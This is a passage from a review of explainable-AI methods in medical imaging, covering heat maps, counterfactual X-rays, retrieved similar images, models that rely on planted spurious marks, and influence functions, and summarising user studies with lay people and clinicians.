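When the patches turned black, no method was clearly better than a random order. All the scores in that column are close to one third, the confidence a model with no information would give each of three categories. This is probably because black squares are unlike anything in the training data, so they disrupt the network's predictions wherever they are. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random order. Whether the maps seem worthless or informative therefore depends on which test is used.

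Poolpol and colleagues trust attention masking most because it doesn't put anything unnatural into the image. That is reasonable, but the method works only for transformers, and their results come from one model, which classified just 57% of the test scans correctly. They argue that the low accuracy matters little, because a correct map should reflect a poor model as faithfully as a good one.

For one malignant tumour, all the methods tied to a particular diagnosis highlighted the lesion, even though their scores in the deletion test differed considerably. A radiologist choosing among these maps by eye could not have picked out the more faithful ones. Some of the other methods in the study, such as plain attention maps, aren't tied to a diagnosis. Their maps would look the same whether they were meant to explain "malignant" or "benign", much like the map of the most prominent object in the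 experiment with photographs.

### Pneumonia X-rays read by people without medical training

Mertes and colleagues tested whether lay people can use such maps, and compared them with counterfactual explanations. They trained AlexNet, a network design from 2012, on 10,403 chest X-rays to tell normal lungs from lungs with opacity. It classified 91.7% of the test X-rays correctly. They chose not to improve it so that participants would also see mistakes.

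The heat maps came from LIME, which highlighted the five most important patches, and from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the score for the predicted category back through the network one layer at a time, dividing it among the units according to how much each contributed, until it reaches the pixels.

The counterfactual was an altered X-ray that the classifier would put in the other category. To make these, the researchers trained two image generators. One turns normal films into films with opacity, and the other does the reverse. Several penalties shape the training:

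- Two further networks try to tell generated films from real ones, which pushes the generators towards realistic results.
- Passing a film through both generators should give back the original, so the generators have a reason to leave the ribs and the outline of the lungs alone.
- A film that already belongs to the target category should stay as it is.
- The classifier itself should assign the altered film to the other category.

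The last penalty makes the result an explanation of this classifier. If the target is "pneumonia", the penalty is p² + (1 − q)², where p and q are the probabilities the classifier gives an altered film for normal and pneumonia. A film with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has a penalty of 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, while one with 0.05 and 0.95 has a penalty of 0.005. Adding this term raised the share of altered films that changed the classifier's answer from 37.75% to 94.68%. Generators trained without it had therefore learned what separates the two sets of films but mostly missed what the classifier responded to.

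The 118 participants came from a crowdworking site. Only eight had experience in health care, but 43 said they had experience with AI. After a tutorial and a quiz, each person saw 12 X-rays with one kind of explanation. A slider blended the original X-ray into the heat map or the altered X-ray. The classifier was wrong about six of the 12 X-rays, three healthy and three with pneumonia.

For each film, participants gave their own diagnosis, predicted the classifier's, and then learned the classifier's actual diagnosis. Mertes and colleagues added the first step because people in a pilot study had tended to assume that the AI reasoned as they did. Yang and colleagues found the same tendency with photographs.

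People who saw altered films predicted the classifier's output much better than either heat map group, by about 1.5 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average person with altered films would have done better than over 90% of the people with heat maps. People who saw altered films were also more satisfied with the explanations and more confident in their correct predictions, but not in their incorrect ones.

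The prediction scores are limited evidence of understanding because participants could read the classifier's prediction off the altered films. An altered film always moves towards the other category, so if the lungs clear up as the slider moves, the classifier must have predicted "pneumonia". Hase and Bansal found the same flaw in simple forward simulation. The heat maps didn't reveal the prediction, since they marked similar places for both categories.

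Participants' written descriptions of what they thought the AI relied on are better evidence. Two raters gave points for mentioning cloudiness or clarity. The group with altered films scored higher than both heat map groups, by 0.66 standard deviations over LIME and 0.85 over LRP. People who had seen heat maps often named parts of the body instead. One thought the abdomen was a focus, and another listed the spine, the heart and the armpits. They could say what the map showed, but they mistook a list of locations for an explanation of how the model made its predictions.

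The raters assumed that the classifier used opacity. It probably did, because the training films differed in opacity and the altered films changed it, but the study had no independent check.

People who saw LIME maps trusted the AI about as much as people who saw altered films, although they were much worse at predicting its output and described it less accurately. Mertes and colleagues say this trust may not have been justified.

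*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review from 2026, calls this the most rigorous study it found, but notes that its non-expert participants limit what it shows about clinicians. The study has different limits as evidence about lay recipients. No participant saw the X-rays without an explanation, so the heat maps may have helped a little, had no effect or done harm. The study also doesn't report whether any explanation helped people notice when the classifier was wrong.

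Altered films may not help with that. The researchers left out films with abnormalities other than opacity, so their classifier learned to distinguish only normal lungs from lungs with opacity. If a similar classifier labeled the heart failure patient's film "pneumonia", the altered film would presumably show her lung without the white area. She would learn that the whiteness drove the prediction, which she couldn't learn from the red patch. But she still wouldn't learn that the whiteness was fluid, and seeing her lung look healthy without it might make the pneumonia diagnosis more convincing.

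### Radiology reports explained by their key words

A much larger experiment found that explanations did improve lay people's judgments, including when the AI was wrong. It used written reports of scans, not the scans themselves. Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, asked 4,302 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers whether a sentence from a report described something normal or abnormal. A typical sentence was "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear).

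The data were collected in April and May 2019, and the models were support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier that was already old. One model was trained on 727 labelled sentences and classified 89.1% of the test sentences correctly. The other was trained on a fifth of those sentences and classified 70.2% correctly.

The explanation was one added sentence naming words that the AI associates with its diagnosis, such as "normal" and "clear" for a report it called normal. This is a feature attribution reduced to the highest-scoring words. Some workers saw the AI's answer with this sentence, some saw only the answer, and a control group saw neither. Each worker judged one sentence, and Genc and colleagues took the majority vote of three workers as the group's answer.

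Explanations raised accuracy overall. The gain was concentrated in the sentences that the control group had got wrong:

| Sentences the control group got wrong | AI's answer only | AI's answer and key words |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 76.4% correct | 88.9% correct |
| AI wrong | 25% correct | 50% correct |

The second row is unusual because few of the explanations in the earlier experiments helped people reject wrong answers. Genc and colleagues think the key words helped people notice the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, the sentence sometimes named words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality, and people can tell without medical training that "left" isn't a symptom.

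That doesn't mean people then knew the right answer, because guessing between two options would also be correct half the time. The key words may only have stopped people from following the AI. This could still help a patient, because someone who doubts a wrong answer may ask about it.

In the study by Genc and colleagues, no worker gave an answer before seeing the AI's. The mistaken "first impressions" that the paper says people overcame were the answers of three other people who worked without AI. The comparison between the two AI groups is still fair because both judged the same sentences. It shows that key words help with sentences that lay people find hard, but not that anyone changed their mind. The paper also doesn't give percentages for sentences that the control group got right and the AI got wrong, where overreliance does the most damage.

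In the paper's results, explanations significantly improved accuracy when the AI's confidence was low and made almost no difference when it was high. The abstract contradicts this, reporting that explanations work better when the AI is confident. The results make more sense, because people have more to gain from checking a prediction when the AI's confidence is low.

The results of the two lay experiments are consistent because the explanations required different knowledge. Lay readers can judge whether a highlighted word is a good reason for a prediction, but a highlighted part of an X-ray means something only to people who can read X-rays. The altered films helped because they showed what mattered in that area, such as cloudiness, as well as where it was. Highlighted words can still mislead. If a model ignored the "no" in "no evidence of erosion", it could highlight "erosion" as the reason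 for answering "abnormal", and a hurried reader might find that convincing.

### What clinicians do with heat maps

Most clinicians aren't experts in machine learning either, but they can judge whether a highlighted area is medically relevant, so they should be able to use heat maps in a way that patients can't.

When the AI is good, adding a heat map to its prediction helps little. In one experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and it could have come from looking at the scans again, because the neurosurgeons saw the three versions in that order.

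A more important question is whether heat maps protect clinicians from bad AI advice. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) tested this with 457 US hospital clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps, which could have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

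In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025) ran a smaller test in which 31 medical geneticists diagnosed genetic syndromes from 18 photographs of faces. The geneticists answered once alone and again after seeing the AI's prediction, which was wrong for six of the faces. Thirteen of the geneticists also saw heat maps and scores for the eyes, nose and mouth.

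| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Sümer and colleagues, AI right | +19.0 | +14.6 |
| Sümer and colleagues, AI wrong | −21.3 | −20.5 |

Bad predictions did considerable harm in both experiments, and heat maps did not measurably reduce it. In the larger experiment, the difference of about two points between biased AI with and without heat maps was not significant. A much larger protective effect would probably have shown up in that experiment, but the study of faces is too small to rule out such an effect.

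The geneticists' confidence changed in a more encouraging way. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 points with heat maps and by 0.056 without, on a five-point scale. When the AI was right, their confidence rose more with heat maps than without. The maps may have made them a little more critical, but these differences are small compared with the variation between participants, and the extra doubt didn't lead to better answers.

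One photograph shows how a map can mislead an expert. The child had Kabuki syndrome, but the AI predicted 22q11.2 deletion syndrome with a probability of 89.5%. The map highlighted the eyebrows, which can have a characteristic look in Kabuki syndrome. A geneticist who knew this could have taken the map as a clue to the correct diagnosis, but an expert on the research team thought many clinicians don't know it and the highlighted eyebrows may have distracted them. Accuracy on this photograph fell further in the group with maps than in the group without them.

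In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 33 physicians and medical students (15% were students) compared eight ways of explaining an AI's diagnosis. They judged one correct and one incorrect diagnosis with each method. Across all methods, half of the participants trusted the incorrect diagnoses. Participants made the most false diagnoses with heat maps, but each method had only one incorrect case, so that image may just have been harder.

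The physicians' ratings are easier to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 5, heat maps scored 2.73 for understandability, lower than the 3.24 for no explanation. The physicians also thought that heat maps slowed them down. They preferred a box drawn around the disease together with a written report, which scored 4.18. Even with this combination, 32% of diagnoses were false and 20% were partly false. A box and a report look like a colleague's work and describe what is supposedly wrong with the patient, but they may not show what drove the model's prediction.

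Surgeons were also unimpressed by saliency maps. In *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition*, Khan, Adams and colleagues (2026) showed 47 neurosurgeons a frame from a pituitary operation on which an AI had outlined important structures. Of the five kinds of added information the surgeons rated, saliency maps got the lowest average score, 3.62 out of 5, and did not rank significantly above the outlines alone. Maps of how certain the AI was about each area came first, with 4.18. One surgeon complained that with the saliency map, "you know it is looking there but not whether it's confident about its predictions".

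Khan and colleagues drew these displays by hand in image-editing software, so the surgeons rated the idea of a saliency map, not the output of a real method. Their preference also isn't evidence about accuracy. A certainty map can be wrong too, since a model may assign high confidence to its mistakes. But the surgeons' complaint is fair, because they wanted to know when to rely on the AI and a saliency map doesn't show this.

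### From clinicians to patients

If specialists can't catch a wrong diagnosis with the help of a heat map, patients probably can't either. To reject a diagnosis because of a heat map, a person has to know that the highlighted area doesn't fit the disease. Clinicians often have that knowledge and still followed the AI, while patients rarely have it and the map doesn't provide it.

Other difficulties apply less readily to patients. Physicians rated heat maps lower partly because they slowed their work, and surgeons worried about clutter on the screen during an operation, but a patient at home has time to look. A wrong prediction can also lead clinicians away from a correct judgment of their own. When the AI was wrong, the geneticists gave about 0.2 fewer correct answers per photograph, but a patient who couldn't have named any syndrome wouldn't have answered correctly anyway. The harm to her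 would come from what she does next, such as refusing a second test because the picture looked so clear.

Physicians dislike heat maps, but patients may not. The crowdworkers who saw LIME maps trusted the AI about as much as those who saw the better explanation. People who can't see what is missing from a map may be more content with it than those who can, so patients' satisfaction would be weak evidence that the maps had helped them.

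The lay participants in these experiments were also not patients. They judged strangers' films and reports for a small payment, usually after a tutorial. A patient looking at a film of her own lungs may study the map more carefully, or may be too frightened to take it in. She would normally also have a physician to discuss it with, and none of these experiments tested whether that helps.

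## Similar past images shown to support a diagnosis

A heat map marks an area of the patient's image, but a patient who can't read the image doesn't know what the area means. Some medical software instead looks up similar images from earlier patients with known diagnoses. Researchers call this content-based image retrieval.

Suppose a man has a dark spot on his back, and his doctor photographs it with a dermatoscope, a magnifier used on skin. The software searches an archive for the closest images by comparing lists of numbers, much as in the search for similar digits. It returns 15 images with their diagnoses: eight melanomas (the deadliest skin cancer), five ordinary moles and two seborrhoeic keratoses (harmless growths). Some systems also show a predicted label, such as "melanoma, 0.7", while others show only the images and leave the diagnosis to the user.

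### Explaining the model or informing about the patient

The man could take the eight melanomas as the reason the software predicted melanoma, or as a reason to believe that he has one. If he takes them as the software's reason, the images are a nearest-case explanation and should reflect what drove the prediction. Otherwise he is treating them as evidence about his skin, and their value depends on whether spots that resemble his in these ways usually turn out to be melanomas.

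Images that explain a network's prediction may not be useful evidence for a diagnosis. Doctors sometimes lay a ruler next to a spot before photographing it. If a network had learned to associate rulers with melanoma, and the man's photograph included one, the search might return melanomas with rulers beside them. These images would explain the prediction well because they would show what the network responded to, but they wouldn't help diagnose his spot. A dermatologist could instead pick three textbook melanomas with the same irregular border as the man's spot. Those would be useful evidence, but they wouldn't explain the network's prediction.

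Even when the resemblance is medically relevant, the number of melanomas among the retrieved images can mislead. Suppose that out of 100 spots that look like the man's, 10 are melanomas and 90 are moles. The archive contains all the melanomas but only one in five of the moles, because doctors rarely keep pictures of harmless spots. It therefore has 10 melanomas and 18 moles, and about five of the 15 retrieved images will be melanomas. The man would infer a risk of one in three when his actual risk is one in ten. The same 15 images could still be an entirely correct explanation of the network's prediction, since a network trained on that archive would have learned from the same skewed mixture.

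The two purposes also call for different tests, because an explanation has to be checked against the model and evidence has to be checked against what patients turned out to have. Tschandl, Argenziano and colleagues (2018) ran the second kind of test in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Content Based Dermatoscopic Image Retrieval with Deep Classification Features*, comparing the accuracy of diagnoses based on retrieved skin images with that of a network's predictions. Two of the skin experiments described below, one with clinicians and one with graduate students, drew on their search method.

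### Seeing which resemblances matter

Someone comparing a bee eater with three lorikeets knows to look at the plumage and ignore the branch. Comparing medical images takes the same kind of knowledge, which most people don't have. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) studied pathologists, who diagnose cancer from tissue under a microscope. In prostate cancer, how much the glands have fused helps to separate grade 3 from grade 4, and the grade usually determines the treatment. But two samples can also look alike because both contain too much dye. One pathologist said of an irrelevant match, "yes it looks like this image, but it's not important".

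A lay reader could have seen the resemblance but couldn't have dismissed it. English speakers had the same problem with Kannada numerals.

A lay person can look carefully at an image and still ignore a part that matters for the diagnosis. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) describes one clue that people often miss. Years of sunlight cause actinic keratoses, so the skin around these growths is always sun-damaged. Grad-CAM maps showed that a network gave more weight to the surrounding skin when it predicted this diagnosis than when it predicted others. The researchers then taught the clue to 189 medical students who had just had an introductory lecture on skin images. The students' share of right answers for actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%, while their overall score rose by only about four points. There was no comparison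 group without the extra lesson, so practice may explain part of the gain. Still, a sensible person would ignore the background in a photograph of a bird, or a ruler next to a mole, and could wrongly ignore the surrounding skin for the same reason.

Cai and colleagues let experts choose which similarities matter. Their search tool, SMILY, represents each tissue image as 128 numbers. A pathologist can crop the image to the relevant part, pick out good results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a medical concept such as "fused glands".

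To make a slider, pathologists first mark which images in a sample show the concept. A simple classifier then finds the boundary between images with the concept and images without it, and the direction at right angles to this boundary stands for "more of the concept". If q is the list of numbers for the patient's image and V is that direction, setting the slider to 0.5 starts a new search from:

q′ = q + 0.5 × V

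If each image were described by only two numbers, moving from a patient's image at (3, 1) in the direction (0, 2) could give a new starting point of (3, 2). The tool then shows the images closest to that point. Pathologists who didn't know which results came from the slider rated the presence of the chosen concept in the results at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it.

The sliders still sometimes returned harmless tissue that looked diseased. At its highest setting, the "fused glands" slider returned some images with small dots that looked like heavily fused glands. The pathologists found these results jarring, but a patient would have had no reason to question them.

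Twelve pathologists then each diagnosed six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed, using SMILY for three and a conventional search for the other three. They rated the images they found with SMILY as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and the system as more capable (6.0 against 4.7). Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the tools, but with only 36 diagnoses per tool, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. The pathologists trusted SMILY more, but the study did not show that it made them more accurate.

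These tools make the retrieved images more useful as evidence for a diagnosis but less useful as an explanation of a network's prediction. The network behind SMILY was not trained to diagnose, so it made no diagnostic prediction to explain. Even with a diagnostic network, once a pathologist has moved a slider, the results no longer show which images are closest to the patient's by the network's own measure of similarity.

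Steering the search can also weaken the evidence. Some pathologists felt reassured when each new search returned more images with the diagnosis they suspected. But if someone marks three grade 3 images as good matches and asks for more like them, the search will return more grade 3 images whatever the patient has. Cai and colleagues recognise this risk of confirmation bias, though they saw no sign that it had made diagnoses worse.

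### Clinicians given images, probabilities or boxes

Most of the larger experiments tested clinicians. Tschandl and Rinner's main study had 302 participants, including 169 dermatologists, 77 dermatology residents and 38 general practitioners. Participants sorted each skin image into one of seven categories, first without help and then with one kind of support. The kinds of support included the network's probability for each category and retrieval, which showed the four closest archive images from each category.

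| | Probabilities | Retrieved images |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on accuracy | rose from 63.6% to 77.0% | no improvement |
| Average time to answer | 4.6 seconds | 16.5 seconds |

Participants rarely enlarged the retrieved images, and did so less and less as they went on.

The experiment didn't test whether past cases are a good way to explain a prediction. The retrieval display contained four images from every category whatever the network predicted, so it didn't reveal the network's answer, as the probabilities did. Each batch had equal numbers from every category, and on average the network recognised 77.7% of the images in a category. Someone who simply copied its top answer would have scored about 78%, almost exactly what participants achieved with the probabilities. The study shows that clinicians gain more from a good network's answer than from 28 pictures they have to interpret themselves.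 Tschandl and Rinner add that another form of retrieval might still help.

They also found that the least experienced clinicians gained the most from AI support, and that wrong support misled clinicians at every level of experience. When the researchers altered the probabilities to favour a random wrong diagnosis, a median gain of 9.5 points became a loss of 6.3. Both findings concern probabilities, so they don't show whether beginners would gain more than experts from retrieved images, or whether images would mislead people less.

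A pathologist in Cai and colleagues' study wanted to use a search to answer the question "what else could this look like?" A display with several possible diagnoses keeps the alternatives in view, but it may not protect against errors. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, in which radiologists used advice from a language model. Advice laid out as a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions, while step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses. This advice was text, and archive images might work differently, but listing alternatives evidently doesn't guarantee that people will consider them.

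A 2022 study of chest X-ray diagnosis compared past images with highlighted regions more directly. In it, 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight patients with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right for six patients and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the important areas of the patient's X-ray. Others saw one X-ray typical of the AI's diagnosis, with a note that the AI had found the patient's X-ray similar to it. Radiologists prepared both kinds of explanation, so neither came from a real model.

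| | Boxes | Comparison X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Right diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was correct. When the advice was incorrect, the difference was not significant, but each physician saw only two such cases, so the experiment could have missed a real difference. Physicians also agreed with the advice more quickly when they saw boxes, whether or not the advice was correct.

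The largest differences were for a broken rib, which 64% of physicians diagnosed correctly with boxes and 46% with the comparison X-ray, and for a hiatus hernia (97% and 80%). At least for the rib, this is probably because physicians have to find the fracture before they can judge it, and a box shows them where it is, unlike another patient's X-ray.

Every physician in this experiment saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether either kind was better than none. As with heat maps, neither kind kept physicians from following wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, about three quarters of the diagnoses were wrong too, even though the physicians could read X-rays and had looked at each one before seeing the advice.

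### People without medical training

*How Users Perceive Content-Based Image Retrieval for Identifying Skin Images* (Sadeghi, Chilana and Atkins, 2018) tested 16 graduate students who were not medical experts. After a ten-minute tutorial on four kinds of skin lesion, each student classified 20 images without help and 20 with the 15 most similar archive images on the screen. Half of the images in each set showed cancers. The table shows how many answers were right out of 80 for each diagnosis.

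| Diagnosis | Without retrieved images | With retrieved images |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 50 | 72 |
| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 29 | 19 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 49 | 57 |
| Melanoma | 37 | 49 |

The paper reports that overall accuracy rose significantly, from 51.56% to 60.94%. (The last column adds up to 197 right answers, but the paper's total is 195.) Confidence, converted to percentages, rose from 71.57% to 78.16% for right answers and only from 67.22% to 69.74% for wrong ones. This is a better result than with dog breeds, where similar pictures led people to accept more wrong labels. But the tasks differed, because the students chose among four diagnoses instead of accepting or rejecting one predicted label, and the search could return images from all four categories.

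This result calls for caution. Only four images appeared in both halves of the experiment, so the 20 shown with retrieved images may have been easier. The researchers varied which half came first, which controls for practice and fatigue but not for differences between the images.

The other reason is that participants may not have compared the images. A person who sees eight melanomas, five moles and two keratoses can answer "melanoma" just by counting. The drop for seborrhoeic keratosis, though not significant, fits this explanation. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that the archive contained few images of this growth, so few came up in the results. Anyone who counted would then have chosen a more common diagnosis. The paper doesn't report how often the most frequent diagnosis among the 15 images was correct, so we can't tell whether participants did better or worse than if they had always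 chosen it.

In the first author's master's thesis, a larger sample of 34 people without medical training was also more accurate and more confident overall with retrieved images (SadeghiSheikhTabaghi, 2018). The thesis comes from the same project and its sample may include the 16 students, so it isn't independent confirmation.

The most impressive result with lay people involved no trained model. In Edinburgh in 2010, 20 members of the public tried to match 12 photographs of skin lesions with reference images by moving through three screens, each with up to 12 images, and clicking on the one that looked most similar. They ended at an image with the right diagnosis in 96% of cases. Medical students who named the same lesions without reference images were right 16% of the time before a two-week dermatology placement and 51% after it.

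The comparison makes the lay participants look more skilled than they were, because finding a match is easier than naming a disease from memory. The researchers also chose typical examples of only five conditions, and melanoma was not one of them. Most importantly, they arranged the screens by hand, mainly by their own judgment of visual similarity and partly by diagnosis. The participants could rely on overall appearance because people with medical knowledge had already decided which images belonged together. An automatic search has to group images using its lists of numbers, and a lay reader can't easily tell when it has grouped them by something irrelevant.

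This matters outside the laboratory because people already look for pictures of their symptoms. Eleven of the 16 students in Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment had searched for medical images before, most of them to diagnose themselves. They complained mainly that the results were untrustworthy or irrelevant. An archive with confirmed diagnoses addresses the complaint about trust, but students who were shown the archive images still gave the wrong answer for 31 of 80 melanomas.

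## Models trained to rely on a misleading mark

A network that treats a ruler as a sign of melanoma relies on a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. Such a network can classify nearly all its test images correctly if they come from the same clinics as the training images, and then fail where doctors don't use rulers. Test accuracy doesn't reveal the fault, so an explanation could be especially useful. Researchers can also plant the misleading mark themselves, so they know what the model relies on and what a correct explanation should show.

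### Snow behind the wolves

The best-known evidence that explanations expose such models comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME. The researchers picked 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They trained a simple classifier on these, using features from one of Google's neural networks. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

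They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again.

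| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is better evidence than most of the ratings in other experiments, because the students had to name what the model relied on and the researchers knew the answer. Three evaluators read each student's reasoning and decided by majority whether it mentioned the background.

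But the experiment had no comparison group. Nearly half the students had named snow before they saw any explanation, and the two mistakes were a strong clue. Some of the others might have worked it out just by looking at the photographs again. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations made them distrust bad models in particular or models in general.

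Two other experiments in the paper used people from Amazon Mechanical Turk who knew something about religion but weren't experts in machine learning. In the first, two classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. One relied partly on details such as header lines and authors' names, many of which the researchers had removed from the other's training data. The classifier that relied on these details did better on posts from the same newsgroups (94.0% against 88.6%), but worse on websites about the same subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants saw the most important words for both classifiers side by side and chose which would work better in the real world. Ribeiro and colleagues tested each version of the explanations on 100 people, and participants were good at choosing with all of them.

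In the second experiment, workers marked words that the worse classifier should ignore. Retraining it without those words made it more accurate on the websites. The work took about 11 minutes in total, over three rounds.

These results are more relevant to lay recipients than the wolf example is. Readers can see that some words, such as an author's name, are poor reasons for an answer, as they can with the key words in radiology reports. In the first of these experiments, participants could also compare the bad model with a better one, which a patient can't do.

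### Planting a tag, stripes or a blur

Six years later, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They imagined an engineer who receives a trained model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and isn't told that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. They asked whether she could find this out from the explanations.

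The models were trained to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, from infancy to after puberty, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. The planted marks were a hospital-style tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, but the blur is not.

To make a model depend on the tag, the researchers pasted it onto the training X-rays of one category, such as hands of children before puberty, and left the other categories alone. A network trained on these images can learn that the tag means "pre-puberty". It doesn't have to, though, because the bones still contain the real evidence. The researchers therefore tested each model before they explained it:

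1. Take images without the mark that the model assigns to some other category.
2. Add the mark and run the model again.
3. Count the share of images that switch to the category the mark belongs to.

If the model places 100 hand X-rays in categories other than "pre-puberty" and 90 of them switch to "pre-puberty" once the tag is added, its score is 0.9. The researchers treated a model as dependent on the mark if its score was above 0.85. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for all three marks and every category. This check doesn't use any explanation method, and it makes the study much more informative than one that only assumes what the model learned.

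### Three ways to compare the heat maps

Adebayo and colleagues then compared heat maps from the two kinds of model, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and over 0.75 as high.

The known-signal measure applies when the engineer already suspects the tag. She gives the tag-dependent model an X-ray with a tag, and the researchers compare the model's map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A high value is good because it means the two maps are similar.

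The cause-for-concern measure applies when a user doesn't suspect anything and has only X-rays without tags. It compares the tag-dependent model's maps of these X-rays with a normal model's. A high value is bad because it means the faulty model's maps look like the normal model's.

The false-alarm measure tests whether a sound model can look faulty. It compares the two models' maps of tagged X-rays. A second version compares the normal model's map with the ideal map of the tag. High values are bad here too, because the normal model doesn't rely on the tag.

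The table gives the results for the tag on hand X-rays. The first three methods are based on gradients. SmoothGrad adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradient maps.

| Measure | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (high is good) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Cause for concern (high is bad) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
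| False alarm, between models (high is bad) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm, against the ideal map (high is bad) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it and it was in the picture. When the mark was a blur, which people would also have trouble seeing, the known-signal values fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps largely failed to highlight it.

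With plain gradients (last row), a normal model's map resembled the ideal map of the tag almost as closely as the tag-dependent model's map did (0.56 against 0.65). Large areas that are dark in both pictures may account for some of the similarity. Even so, a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on the tag.

Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown tag, but the cause-for-concern values support this less clearly. The values are below 0.4 for three of the four methods, which is weak similarity by the paper's own rule, so the two models' maps looked different even on X-rays without tags. Only Guided Backpropagation, which had already failed the scrambling test, produced closely similar maps. The differences might not help the engineer, because she has no normal model for comparison and an unusual map may not look wrong to her. Two normal models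 trained separately might also produce maps this different, but the paper gives no figure for that.

The general conclusion is also disputed. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo and Islas Montero argue that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting spurious signals that nobody knows about in advance.

### Ranking training examples by influence

An explanation can also trace a prediction back to the training data. Suppose a model answers "pre-puberty" for a new X-ray. One could remove one X-ray from the training data, train the model again, see how much the answer changes, and then repeat this for every other training X-ray. With the 12,282 hand X-rays in this study, that would take far too long. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a technique from statistics to estimate the result without retraining. The influence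 of a training example z on a new case t is:

influence(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- L is the loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the label of an example. It is large if the model gives that label a low probability.
- ∇L is the gradient of the loss. It has one entry for each of the model's weights, which gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly.
- H, called the Hessian, is a table of how fast those gradients themselves change as the weights change, averaged over all n training examples. H⁻¹ is its inverse.
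- The sign ᵀ turns the first gradient on its side so that the product comes out as a single number.

Removing z from the training data changes the loss on t by roughly −influence(z, t) / n.

If the model had only one weight, the gradients and H would be ordinary numbers. Say the gradient is −3 for the new case and −4 for the training example, H is 2 and there are 100 training examples. The influence is −(−3) × ½ × (−4) = −6, so removing the example would raise the loss on the new case by 0.06. The example supports the label, because training on it pushed the weight in a direction that also lowers the loss on the new case. Another example with a gradient of +1 has an influence of 1.5. Removing it would lower the loss by 0.015, so it works against the label. If H were 4, both effects would be half as large, because the other training examples would keep the weight from moving as far.

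Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, explain a text classifier's prediction by measuring the loss against the model's own answer. They reverse the sign of the score, so that a positive score marks a training example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its answer.

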